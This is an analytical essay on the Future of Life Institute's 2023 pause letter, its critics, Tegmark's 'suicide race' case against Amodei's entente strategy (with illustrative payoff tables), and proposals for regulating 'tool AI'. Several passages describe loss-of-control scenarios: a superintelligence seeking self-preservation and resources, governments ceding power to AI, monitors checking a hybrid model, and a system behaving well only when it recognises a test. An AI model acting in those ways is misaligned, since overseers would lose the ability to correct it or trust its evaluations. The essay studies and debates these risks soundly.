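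Tegmark called the people running the companies idealists caught in a race that none of them could leave on their own, and did not think they were reckless. A chief executive who stopped training larger models would lose customers to competitors that kept going, and shareholders could replace him with someone more willing. Tegmark calls this kind of trap "Moloch", a nickname for any situation in which competition drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. Overfishing is one example, since a fisherman who holds back only leaves more fish for the others. Social media is another, since a company that made its algorithm less manipulative would have lost revenue to those that did not.

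Tegmark thinks the companies can escape this competition only if all of them come under pressure at once. If the public, and then governments, demand that everyone stop, an executive can tell shareholders that the firm is not falling behind. The letter was meant to create that pressure. That May, Bengio similarly called the competition "a vicious circle" in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, though he had advised on the letter and so was hardly independent.

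The argument depends on what each company would choose if it could be sure its rivals would pause. Suppose two companies both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and each most fears being the only one to stop. If each would also rather pause together than race ahead alone, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, and a public promise by both may be enough to reassure them. But if each would most like to race ahead while the other pauses, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both then have a reason to promise and cheat, so the pause needs an inspector with the power to punish violations.

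FLI wrote mostly as if the companies were in a stag hunt. It believed that they "would like a pause" and hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. As evidence, Tegmark points out in *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a transcript of part of the Fridman interview, that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once things became frightening. That is weak evidence, because an executive risks nothing by saying so. If they had wanted cover for slowing down, they could have got some by signing the letter.

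By September Tegmark was describing their motives differently. He told Albergotti that many people in the race expected the technology to give them enough power to stop everyone behind them. Someone who thinks like that doesn't want to slow down, and a promise from his competitors to pause would only make him more eager to continue. If this is right, a pause would depend mainly on the government moratorium, and the sentence proposing it is the least developed part of the letter.

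FLI and Tegmark both found an encouraging precedent in biology. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar. FLI says the rules built the trust that let the field make huge progress afterwards. It is a good example of researchers stopping before a disaster forced them to. But most of the biologists worked at universities, where no shareholders could dismiss them for stopping. Tegmark's explanation of the AI race is that company leaders face that threat.

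He also disagreed with Altman over how to learn safely. Altman argued for releasing systems early and often while they were still weak, so that society could adapt and mistakes would stay small. Tegmark thought companies had already gone further than this argument could justify. They had taught their models to write code, which might one day let a model improve itself, and connected them to the internet. Russell had argued that nobody should ever teach an AI human psychology, but social media companies had trained algorithms on human behaviour until the algorithms could manipulate people on a large scale. Altman's approach does reveal faults that no laboratory test would find, but it works only while those faults are small enough to survive. Tegmark had made this point in *Life 3.0* using the example of fire and fire extinguishers.

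### Present harms

Some of the angriest criticism came from people whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote lists *Life 3.0* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. On 31 March the four published a reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute.

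DAIR (2023) accuses FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". It argues that by dwelling on the risks of imaginary "digital minds", FLI drew attention away from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. It adds that talk of minds makes a program look like an agent, which shifts blame away from the people who built it. It traces FLI's priorities to longtermism, the view that people should give great moral weight to the far future, and considers that view a dangerous ideology.

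They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output. They thought FLI had accepted the race as inevitable and was arguing only about its speed.

FLI replied that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. Tegmark said in September that the two kinds of harm need the same rules. He expected "a lot of lesser disasters" before anything that threatened human survival, and he wanted companies to be liable for them, partly to slow development and build a culture of safety.

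The critics overstate their case when they write that FLI "addresses none of the ongoing harms", since a few lines earlier they welcome its proposal to label synthetic media. FLI also mentions propaganda, job losses and liability. But they are right about its priorities. The only immediate step FLI asked for was a pause in training models that did not exist yet. Six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have done nothing for a worker already filtering the output of existing systems. Neither side offered evidence on whether worry about the future takes attention away from the present, and a politician alarmed by one danger of AI might well become more willing to regulate the others.

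### Asking for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wrote in TIME on 29 March that he had refused to sign the letter because he thought FLI understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He added that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed, who included Nate Soares, his institute's director.

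Yudkowsky thought FLI was worried about the wrong threshold. FLI wrote about systems that are "human-competitive" at general tasks, while he cared about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the danger begins, so a company might cross the line without noticing, and that six months of writing protocols would not fix this. He wanted a worldwide moratorium with no end date.

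Like him, Tegmark thought that a company that soon built AGI out of systems nobody understood would lose control of it. But he defended the smaller request as a way to start a conversation. He told Albergotti that many people had been anxious about AI but hadn't admitted it for fear of being called scaremongers, and that his "key goal" had been to make the subject respectable. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said.

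That sounds convenient, since the pause had not happened, and in April he had told Fridman that public pressure could bring about a coordinated one. But he had been just as gloomy about a pause when he spoke to Wiblin in 2022, so he probably did not expect the companies to obey. The strategy still had a drawback. Tens of thousands of people signed a demand that its main organiser did not expect anyone to meet soon, and much of the public argument was about whether six months was feasible or useful. Yudkowsky's request was even less likely to succeed, but it was clear what he thought was necessary.

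### Imagined harm

A year after the letter, Mathias Sundin objected to its premise in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, arguing that a terrible event does not become likely just because we can imagine it. The Omega story is an example of how a vivid scenario can turn out to be wrong, since, as Sundin complains, AI did not spread that way.

This is plainly right as logic, and it exposes a gap. FLI gave no probability for losing control of civilisation and did not explain how GPT-4's successor would cause it. It asked "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", which has only one possible answer and assumes that the risk is large enough to matter.

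Tegmark had already answered this kind of doubt before Sundin wrote. He cited Turing's 1951 warning and said nobody had convincingly refuted it. People had ignored it, he said, because they thought they had decades, but by September 2023 company leaders and researchers were telling him that AGI might be one or two years away. He added that the forecasting site Metaculus put it in 2026. It is now 2026, and researchers disagree about whether any system qualifies as AGI. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to say their products are about to change everything, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism.

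FLI's other answer does not depend on a date. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it wrote in the FAQ, but if not, the consequences would be profound. The dispute is then about the burden of proof. Sundin wants a reason to expect harm before anyone stops, while Tegmark wants a reason to expect safety before anyone continues. Tegmark's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

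Albergotti pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Regulators test drugs that already exist, but by the time a superintelligence exists it may be too late to test it. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research, such as work on dangerous viruses. Albergotti objected that there had been a lab leak anyway, which is one disputed account of how the Covid-19 pandemic began, and Tegmark answered that this would call for stricter rules. His reply is sound, but it leaves him with a harder problem than the FDA has, because drug trials follow a known method and nobody has a test that would show a superintelligence to be controllable.

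A year without catastrophe is little evidence for Sundin's view either, since FLI was warning about systems that companies had not yet built. Most people accept some precaution against harms that have never happened, as long as there is a plausible mechanism and the damage would be permanent. Tegmark needed an argument about the mechanism, but the letter, at little more than a page and a half, hardly contains one.

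### What changed afterwards

No leading laboratory paused in response. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure for larger models. The laboratories that halted some of their training in 2026 did so after incidents of their own.

FLI's claim to success therefore rests on the debate. Tegmark said he was "overwhelmed" by it, and listed Senate hearings, politicians who now felt comfortable asking questions, and people from far outside AI who objected to "tech bros" deciding the future. FLI also reported in its FAQ that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. The Senate invited Tegmark to its AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023, where he submitted *Written Statement of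 Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023). TIME wrote in September that the letter had helped bring AI safety into the public consciousness.

Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that two months after the letter, Altman, Hassabis and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. This fits Tegmark's story that people needed someone else to speak first. But the second footnote of his own letter is evidence against it. There FLI cites Hassabis urging caution in January 2023 and Altman admitting on 16 March that he was a little scared, both before the letter was published. The executives were already willing to talk about danger, and they signed the statement, which asked nothing of them, but not the letter calling for a pause.

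It is even harder to credit FLI with the government measures Aguirre lists: President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government, the summit in Britain where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU's AI Act. He praises them but doesn't quite claim credit for them, and his caution is justified. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT was released four months before the letter, and GPT-4 came out the same month as the letter, so politicians would have had plenty of reasons to hold hearings without FLI.

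Tegmark also told Albergotti that opinion polls had changed since the letter, and cited a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He gave no earlier figure, so the poll does not show a change. The letter probably made the idea of slowing down easier to discuss, because it gave journalists a simple demand and a list of famous supporters. It is impossible to say how much of the later concern would have come without it.

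Aguirre was firmer, saying the year had shown "beyond all doubt" that developers cared most about speed and their own competitive position. But companies trapped in the way Tegmark described would have behaved the same, so their behavior didn't prove this. Either reading leads to Aguirre's practical conclusion: "Safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside." In 2023 FLI had asked the companies first and mentioned governments as the alternative, but a year later it was addressing lawmakers.

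## The argument that the AGI race is a "suicide race"

By 2024 FLI wanted governments to impose safety requirements on AI companies. A government that does so holds back its own companies, while a rival government, nearly always China in American debates, may not do the same. Tegmark answers that nobody could keep control of AGI, so a country gains nothing by building it first.

### "But China!"

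Tegmark used the phrase "suicide race" on an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast released on 13 April 2023. A commenter on Madhav's *Summary* of the interview quoted the line as "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race" and found it a compelling reply to the view that the United States had to push ahead or fall behind China.

The phrase appeared in TIME twelve days later. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and goes through people's excuses for not deflecting it, including "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". Under that heading he answers the loudest objection he heard to the 2023 letter, "But China!". He argues that a six-month pause would not change who won a geopolitical race, and that losing control to Chinese minds is no scarier than losing it to "alien digital minds that don't care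 about humans". He concludes that the race is "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

The point about six months doesn't support a longer halt, so Tegmark's later demands rest on the claim about losing control. FLI hardly explained in the letter how that would happen, but Tegmark does in TIME, starting from Good's intelligence explosion. As AI approaches human level, fewer people are needed to improve it, until none are. Work that takes researchers years might then take machines weeks or hours. To readers who doubt that large language models could improve themselves so fast, he replies that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. He argues that better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain did better physics than GPT-4 with far less training data and 12 watts of power, and that an AGI could look for them.

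A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would then try to preserve itself and collect resources, and people might die as a side effect, like the ants in his 2017 comparison. This is a plausible account of how control could fail, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is, and a government deciding whether to race needs at least a rough one.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

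Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also takes loss of control seriously, but he reached a different conclusion about China. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy in the way he expects it to improve health, since better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", so he wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks.

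His "current guess" at the best way to get there is an "entente strategy", a term from a paper then forthcoming at the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead, perhaps a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and denying chips to its adversaries. It would turn that lead into military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits too.

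Amodei thinks this could at best lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hopes uncensored AI would help dissidents inside repressive states. He warns that the plan would be very difficult and would require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how much carrot and how much stick to use.

A policy paper from the Hoover Institution (2024), a research centre at Stanford, similarly urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Tegmark says some people privately call the strategy "crush China", but Amodei's version ends in a bargain that China could accept. That version still assumes that the coalition can control the AI it builds, which Tegmark disputes.

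### Tegmark's four premises

In *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month, Tegmark quotes Amodei's plan at length and says that "scaling quickly" is jargon for racing to build AGI. His argument against it has four premises:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will race too.
2. Both sides will cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. Someone will then build AGI before anyone knows how to align or control it.
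4. An AGI that nobody controls will take power from every government, including the one whose companies built it.

The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race, Tegmark writes, "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line".

Tegmark says the entente strategy "virtually guarantees" the first premise. He is probably right that China would respond, since governments seldom ignore a rival's bid for military superiority. But a commenter on the essay asked whether China would hold back if the West did. If China will race whatever the United States does, dropping the entente strategy won't stop the race.

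As evidence of corner-cutting, he says the leading companies spend far less on control than on making their systems more capable, and that safety staff have resigned in protest. This is good evidence that commercial competition leads to haste, but weaker evidence about a coalition with a long lead, which could slow down near the end. Another commenter asked how the size of the lead would change the risk, which matters because Amodei wants to deny China chips partly to create such a lead.

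Tegmark gives the most space to the third premise. He expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model connected to long-term memory, databases and programs that run code. He says research on controlling such hybrids is so primitive that it is hardly a coherent field. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claims to have a secret plan, he will argue that it is lying, because a company with a plan would have reason to publish it. If it lost the race, it would still want its rival's AGI to be under control.

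The argument about secret plans overlooks some possibilities. A company might have only a partial plan, or might believe that its rivals would ignore a published one. Commenters also pointed to plans already published. One, Noosphere89, proposed training a model on large amounts of data about human values before it becomes clever enough to fool its evaluators. Another thought the hybrid design would make control easier, because a monitor could check everything the model sends to a compiler or writes to its memory. The commenter thought this might contain an AGI, but probably not a superintelligence.

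Tegmark told Noosphere89 that the plan had no theorems, proofs or numerical limits on risk. He thinks an AGI needs all of these, because regulators already demand numbers for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. Noosphere89 thought proof was unnecessary and several imperfect safeguards together could be enough. Tegmark has a good case for asking for numbers before anyone launches an AGI. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that control will probably fail, and he needs some estimate of the danger before he can call the race suicide.

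The last premise also has opponents, whom Tegmark calls the "replacement" school. They think it would be fine for smarter machines to succeed humanity. He names Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for accelerating AI, and predicts that they would lose a global referendum. A commenter asked what a referendum in the 17th century would have said about the Industrial Revolution. Tegmark was "somewhat horrified" by the comparison, since the Industrial Revolution did not replace all humans. Another commenter had read Verdon's posts and concluded that he expects either humans or their values to survive. Few people, then, accept the outcome Tegmark describes, and almost no one who has to make policy would reject the premise.

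### How likely loss of control is

A month later, Tegmark wrote about the risk with more certainty. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, a statement dated 20 November, Tegmark (2024) called this a suicide race and a threat to national security. He argued that a race would leave no time to solve the control problem and would give each side "every incentive to cede decisions and power to the AI itself". The United States might then have an AI it could not control in charge of its financial networks or nuclear weapons.

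In this route to disaster, generals and officials could hand over one decision after another because the other side's machines were faster, then find that they could no longer take back control, even if no AI had escaped from a laboratory. This is easier to believe than an escape, because each step would look sensible to the person taking it.

Tegmark weakened the statement by accusing the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. He wrote that the leading experts agree there is no way to predict or control such a system. Many of them say that nobody has a reliable method today, but they disagree about whether someone will find one in time. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that control will fail, any more than it establishes that AGI is "almost certainly controllable".

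*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, retells a story it calls apocryphal about the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton. He supposedly supported the first nuclear test because he and his colleagues had put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The paper names the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant" after him. According to the paper, Turing and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought this probability high enough to make loss of control the default outcome.

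The paper also points out that if people have to pass the test of control repeatedly, and one failure is permanent, their chance of staying in control shrinks exponentially. With a 5% risk each time, the chance of passing all ten of ten tests is only about 60%. A country that crossed the finish line safely would still have to keep control afterwards. This supports Tegmark's case, although the paper adds that wise policy may make the tests much less frequent.

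Amodei answered in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which rejects the argument that training will inevitably make an AI seek power. He thinks this argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, while researchers at Anthropic have found that models pick up a mix of humanlike motives. But he accepts that models behave in strange and unpredictable ways, and he calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He also thinks AI might build its own successors without help within one to two years. He and Tegmark agree about how fast AI is advancing and what kind of danger it poses, and disagree mostly about how probable that danger is.

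### An illustration with numbers

How much that number matters depends on what each country stands to gain and lose. The figures here are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Two states each decide whether to race or hold. If one wins the race and controls its AGI, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the winner loses control, each state loses 100. If both hold, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and the loss from a controlled victory cancel out on average. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in loss of control. The table gives the average result for the first state.

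| | The rival holds | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The first state holds** | 0 | −10 − 90*p* |
| **The first state races** | 10 − 110*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival holds, racing alone brings 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, an average of 10 − 110*p*. That is better than holding only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Tegmark therefore doesn't have to show that loss of control is the default outcome, because a one-in-ten chance would be enough to make starting the race a mistake if the other side stayed out. Noosphere89 put Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 5–25%, and most of that range is above the threshold.

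If the rival races anyway, holding averages −10 − 90*p* and joining averages −100*p*, so joining is better by 10 − 10*p*, which is positive for every *p* below 1. At *p* = 0.3, for example, joining averages −30 and holding −37. The danger exists whether or not the first state takes part, and taking part gives it an even chance of winning. This is the arithmetic behind "But China!", and it applies even for someone who thinks disaster is likely.

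At *p* = 0.3, racing is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 77% likely to race. At *p* = 0.9, the state would need to be about 99% sure. The riskier AGI looks, the more certain a government must be that its rival will race before racing makes sense, which is why Tegmark puts so much effort into persuading governments that the risk is high.

Tegmark's second premise is that competition makes both sides careless, so *p* should be higher when two states race than when one does. The calculation so far has kept it the same. Suppose *p* is 0.3 when the rival races alone. Holding back then has an average payoff of −37, and joining is worse if it raises *p* above 0.37. Staying out is therefore the better choice, even though the rival is already racing, if joining would add more than seven percentage points to the risk.

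This is the best argument for stopping alone, but it conflicts with the first premise. If a second racer adds that much danger, a Chinese government that understood the situation would stay out of an American race, and the entente strategy would not guarantee that China followed. The first two premises can both be true only if at least one government misjudges the risk. Tegmark accepts this, writing in the comments that American and Chinese leaders "still haven't fully understood the game theory payout matrix", and he blamed a disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and asbestos.

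If both states hold, each gets 0, and if both race, each averages −100*p*, so holding together is better whenever there is any risk. But when *p* is below 1/11, each would do better by cheating, and when it is above 1/11, each would want to race if it suspected the other of cheating. Both therefore need a way to check. This makes Tegmark's argument much stronger as a case for a mutual, verified halt than as a case for the United States to stop alone. The question of stopping alone came up again after he began asking for a prohibition in 2025.

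### If the rival's victory meant lasting dictatorship

The illustration assumes that defeat by a rival is only a tenth as bad as loss of control, which many supporters of the entente strategy would reject. Noosphere89 thought the central question was whether losing control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarian rule. He guessed that Amodei would put the chance of such rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it.

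If a rival's victory counts as a loss of 50 instead of 10, staying out of a race the rival has started is better than joining only if joining raises the risk of disaster from 0.3 to more than 0.56, rather than 0.37. If permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing control, joining is always better unless it makes disaster certain. But racing alone is still worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 1/11, because a rival who holds back won't win and impose a dictatorship. Fear of dictatorship is therefore a poor reason to start a race, though it is a good reason to join one that a dictatorship has already started.

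Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan to keep control of it would be crazy even for someone who thought dictatorship far more likely than extinction. He expected both countries to keep improving AI that they could control. They would deter each other with nuclear weapons, as they do now, and neither would have a reason to attempt conquest. But this reply assumes that both countries refrain from building AGI, and the people who worry about dictatorship are asking what happens if only one refrains.

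Another commenter observed that the two dangers are not independent, because a permanent dictatorship needs a dictator who controls the AI. Suppose the chance of such a dictatorship is 75% if people keep control. The overall chance is then 60% if the chance of losing control is 20%, but only 7.5% if the chance of losing control is 90%. People who agree completely about the Chinese government can therefore disagree about which danger is greater, just because they disagree about how likely people are to lose control.

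Some commenters also doubted that an American victory would protect democracy. One asked who would ultimately control a superhuman military AI and suggested it would be the president, in which case the country would stay a democracy only as long as the president wanted. Amodei allows for this worry, since he treats the fight for democracy inside each country as a separate problem that an international lead wouldn't solve. The danger also applies to Tegmark's preferred future, in which people keep control of every AI.

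### Agreement or abstention

Tegmark likes to quote the film *WarGames*, in which a computer learns that nuclear war is a game where "the only winning move is not to play". A commenter objected that the only winning move is agreement, which is quite different from not playing. They added that treaties had failed miserably for nuclear weapons and the climate, so people would need a much better kind of treaty.

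Tegmark thinks this gets the order wrong. He told Akash, another commenter, that the US and China would each give up AGI "out of national self-interest", not merely because of an agreement between them. Neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party, he argued, has an interest in letting one of its own country's companies build something that would overthrow it. Once each had stopped its own companies, the two would have a shared reason to stop everyone else. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported that he told a conference in Lisbon that November that no government, including China's, had an incentive to build an AGI that would take away its power. He wanted the two countries to lead a global push against AGI development in places such as North Korea.

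The year before, he had written in TIME that "no player can pause alone". He was explaining why AI companies could not stop, a problem a government can solve by stopping all of its companies at once. But governments compete with each other too. To explain why a government can pause alone when a company can't, he argues that a government would see that the prize is worthless. His argument therefore depends on leaders being convinced of the risk, since a leader who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control would still have strong reason to keep going.

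One commenter pointed out that a leader might accept some chance of losing control to prevent the other side from taking over. Either country could also impose safety standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military. Self-interest would then lead both governments to do this, and each would have good reason to suspect the other.

Another commenter pointed out that warnings can backfire. Some people believe they could build an AGI safely inside a sealed laboratory and study it before deciding whether to use it. If Tegmark convinces them only that AGI is extremely dangerous, they will want to study one before their enemies have it, and they may put more money into the race. He would also have to convince them that it could escape from the laboratory.

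Akash also asked what Tegmark would do if it became clear that China's leaders were trying to get AGI as fast as possible. Tegmark repeated his point about self-interest without answering the question. The entente strategy makes the most sense if China is racing. Tegmark's argument is also weakest in that case, unless American participation would make the race much more dangerous.

One commenter thought both countries would agree to pause AGI development if each could confirm that the other had done so, but that this would be much harder to confirm than a limit on nuclear weapons. Another expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to let personal computers run a self-improving AGI in about ten years, and didn't believe any government would inspect those too. If so, a halt would delay such an AGI by perhaps a decade, which could still be very valuable if researchers used the time to work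 out how to control one.

### What the two governments have done since

The United States openly declared its aim to win the race in July 2025, when the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". A year later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described an administration that puts American AI power ahead of its allies' wishes. But Axios also reported that President Trump had ended up behind an improvised licensing system for AI models, and that government concerns had forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages that June.

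The second report gives Tegmark's theory some support. A government that wanted to win the race still held back one of its own leading companies, without a treaty and without waiting for China. However, it only delayed the release of a finished model and did not stop anyone from training the next one. Delaying a release does little if developers lose control of an AI before releasing it.

Anthropic still wants democracies to lead in AI. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among subjects that deserved more attention. By May 2026 it was calling the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei still wants a coalition of democracies with shared supply chains and tighter controls on chip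 exports.

Amodei has also moved part of the way towards Tegmark's position. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes his June 2026 proposal to let governments block or withdraw powerful models that fail independent tests for four dangers, including loss of control. Amodei thus wants both domestic controls on AI and a lead over other countries. These goals are compatible only if the lead is long enough for a country to use the controls without losing it.

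China's intentions are harder to read. Tegmark wrote in 2024 that its leaders seemed "more concerned" about extinction than Western ones, but Noosphere89 thought the evidence for this was fairly weak. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. That September the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said the company was aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence. A government that feared losing control might well propose cooperation, but so might one that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down. An offer to admit inspectors would be much better evidence, because a government that meant to cheat would have more to lose by making it.

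## "Tool AI" as the alternative to AGI

In the last part of *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that what he calls "tool AI" could give a government that gave up AGI nearly all the medicines, economic growth and military strength that made AGI tempting. He offers tool AI as a replacement for the entente strategy.

### The definition and the policy

Tegmark defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples include the AI work that had just won a Nobel Prize, presumably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He also includes self-driving cars, energy research, personal tutoring and today's military AI, the last because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

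The policy is to go "full steam ahead" with every AI tool that meets national safety standards. The standards would be stricter for tools that could do more harm, just as a hammer needs little or no regulation and fentanyl needs a great deal. Companies would have to show that their products are safe, as drug and aircraft makers already do, so a regulator with doubts could withhold approval. Tegmark says AI is virtually the only American industry without national safety standards, which he attributes to its newness. He expects regulators to harmonise their standards once several countries have them, because that makes exports easier.

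AGI doesn't count as tool AI for now, because nobody knows how to control it. Tegmark would hold it back until it met the standards, and he thinks this would encourage safety research, since a company that learned to control AGI could profit greatly from it. The rules would cover development as well as sale, so a company would have to make its safety case on paper or with weaker systems.

### Failure rates for a machine that doesn't exist

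Tegmark wants companies to back their claims about AGI with numbers. He puts the failure rate of jet engines below one in a million (0.0001%) per hour and the meltdown risk of nuclear reactors below one in a million per year.

Engineers can measure the first of these. If a type of engine runs for *n* hours without failing, they can be about 95% sure that its failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years for one engine or about four months for a thousand running at once.

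Meltdowns are too rare to measure like this, so engineers list the ways a reactor could fail, estimate how likely each one is and combine the results. The result depends on how good the list is. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total. At Tegmark's figure of one in a million a year, the chance of even one meltdown in that time would be about 2%, but there have been at least five, three of them at Fukushima after a tsunami. His figure may suit the newest designs, but it doesn't match the history of commercial reactors.

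Neither method works for AGI at present. Nobody can count failures when the first one might be permanent. A company could quickly collect hours of safe behaviour by running thousands of copies of a system, but the copies would share the same flaws, and a capable system might behave well only when it recognises a test. And nobody can list the ways a neural network might fail without understanding how it works. One commenter on the essay said that engineers can guarantee tolerances for planes and reactors, and compared a reliability score for an AI to giving your uncle an honesty coefficient.

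That leaves mathematical proof, Tegmark's own field of research, but several commenters doubted that it could be applied so broadly. One pointed out that a paper by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed proofs only for devices that an AGI would use, such as a gene sequencer that won't make harmful compounds. Even that would require fully specifying which changes to their bodies people do and don't want. Noosphere89 mentioned a bet, to be settled in 2027, over whether anyone can use formal proof to design three locks that nobody could open illegitimately.

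Tegmark doesn't need to solve this problem for his policy to work, because under his rule a company that can't provide the required number can't launch. For AGI, though, such a standard amounts to an indefinite ban and needs to be justified as one.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, looked for danger signs that a regulator could check without first knowing whether a system is controllable. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence:

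- **Autonomy** is high if a system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality** is high if it works across many subjects, including tasks nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence** is high if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

Aguirre thinks the worst risks arise when all three are high, a combination that he says only humans have so far. Systems that lack one can still do harm, but people can manage them. He compares a chainsaw, which isn't safe but isn't inherently unsafe either, with a pet tiger.

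He would attach legal consequences to this test. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, paying for harm even without proof of carelessness, unless they showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. A licensing scheme would follow, under which developers could train a system high in one property without conditions but would have to register one high in two. For a system high in all three, the government would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Before release, the developer would need a guarantee of bounded risk and a kill switch that nobody could remove.

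As a backstop, Aguirre wants to prohibit any model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or run at more than 10²⁰ per second, until an international agreement raises the limit. He concedes that these limits might not work for long. According to a study he cites, the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, then after five years a model could match the performance that had required 10²⁷ operations using only about 10²⁵, the level at which his plan merely requires a report.

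Aguirre also defines tool AI partly by control. He wants people closely involved in important decisions. Wherever a system acts alone, he wants a numerical guarantee that limits what it can do and "a reason to believe that number". Unlike Tegmark, he uses the three properties to determine how much a developer has to prove.

Tegmark writes that AGI adds little at present beyond what tool AI will deliver, and that a couple of decades' delay would be worth it. Aguirre, by contrast, admits that cures for some diseases would come later, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that people who wait can still build AGI afterwards, while people who rush may lose everything. That is a good argument for delay in general, but it offers little to people who are ill now.

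### Three systems of 2026

The two tests give different answers for systems already in use.

| System | Tegmark's test | Aguirre's test |
|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold | A tool | High in intelligence only, so free to train |
| A chatbot built on a leading model | A tool if the company can show that people control it | High in generality and intelligence, and in autonomy too if the model can easily run as an agent |
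| A coding agent that works for hours | A tool if the company can show that people control it | High in all three, so the government must approve it before training |

Tegmark's and Aguirre's tests agree about AlphaFold but would disagree about an equally narrow program that designed viruses. Like AlphaFold, it would be high only in intelligence, so Aguirre's three properties would put it in the same lenient tier. Tegmark, who sorts products by potential harm, would place it nearer to fentanyl. But Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

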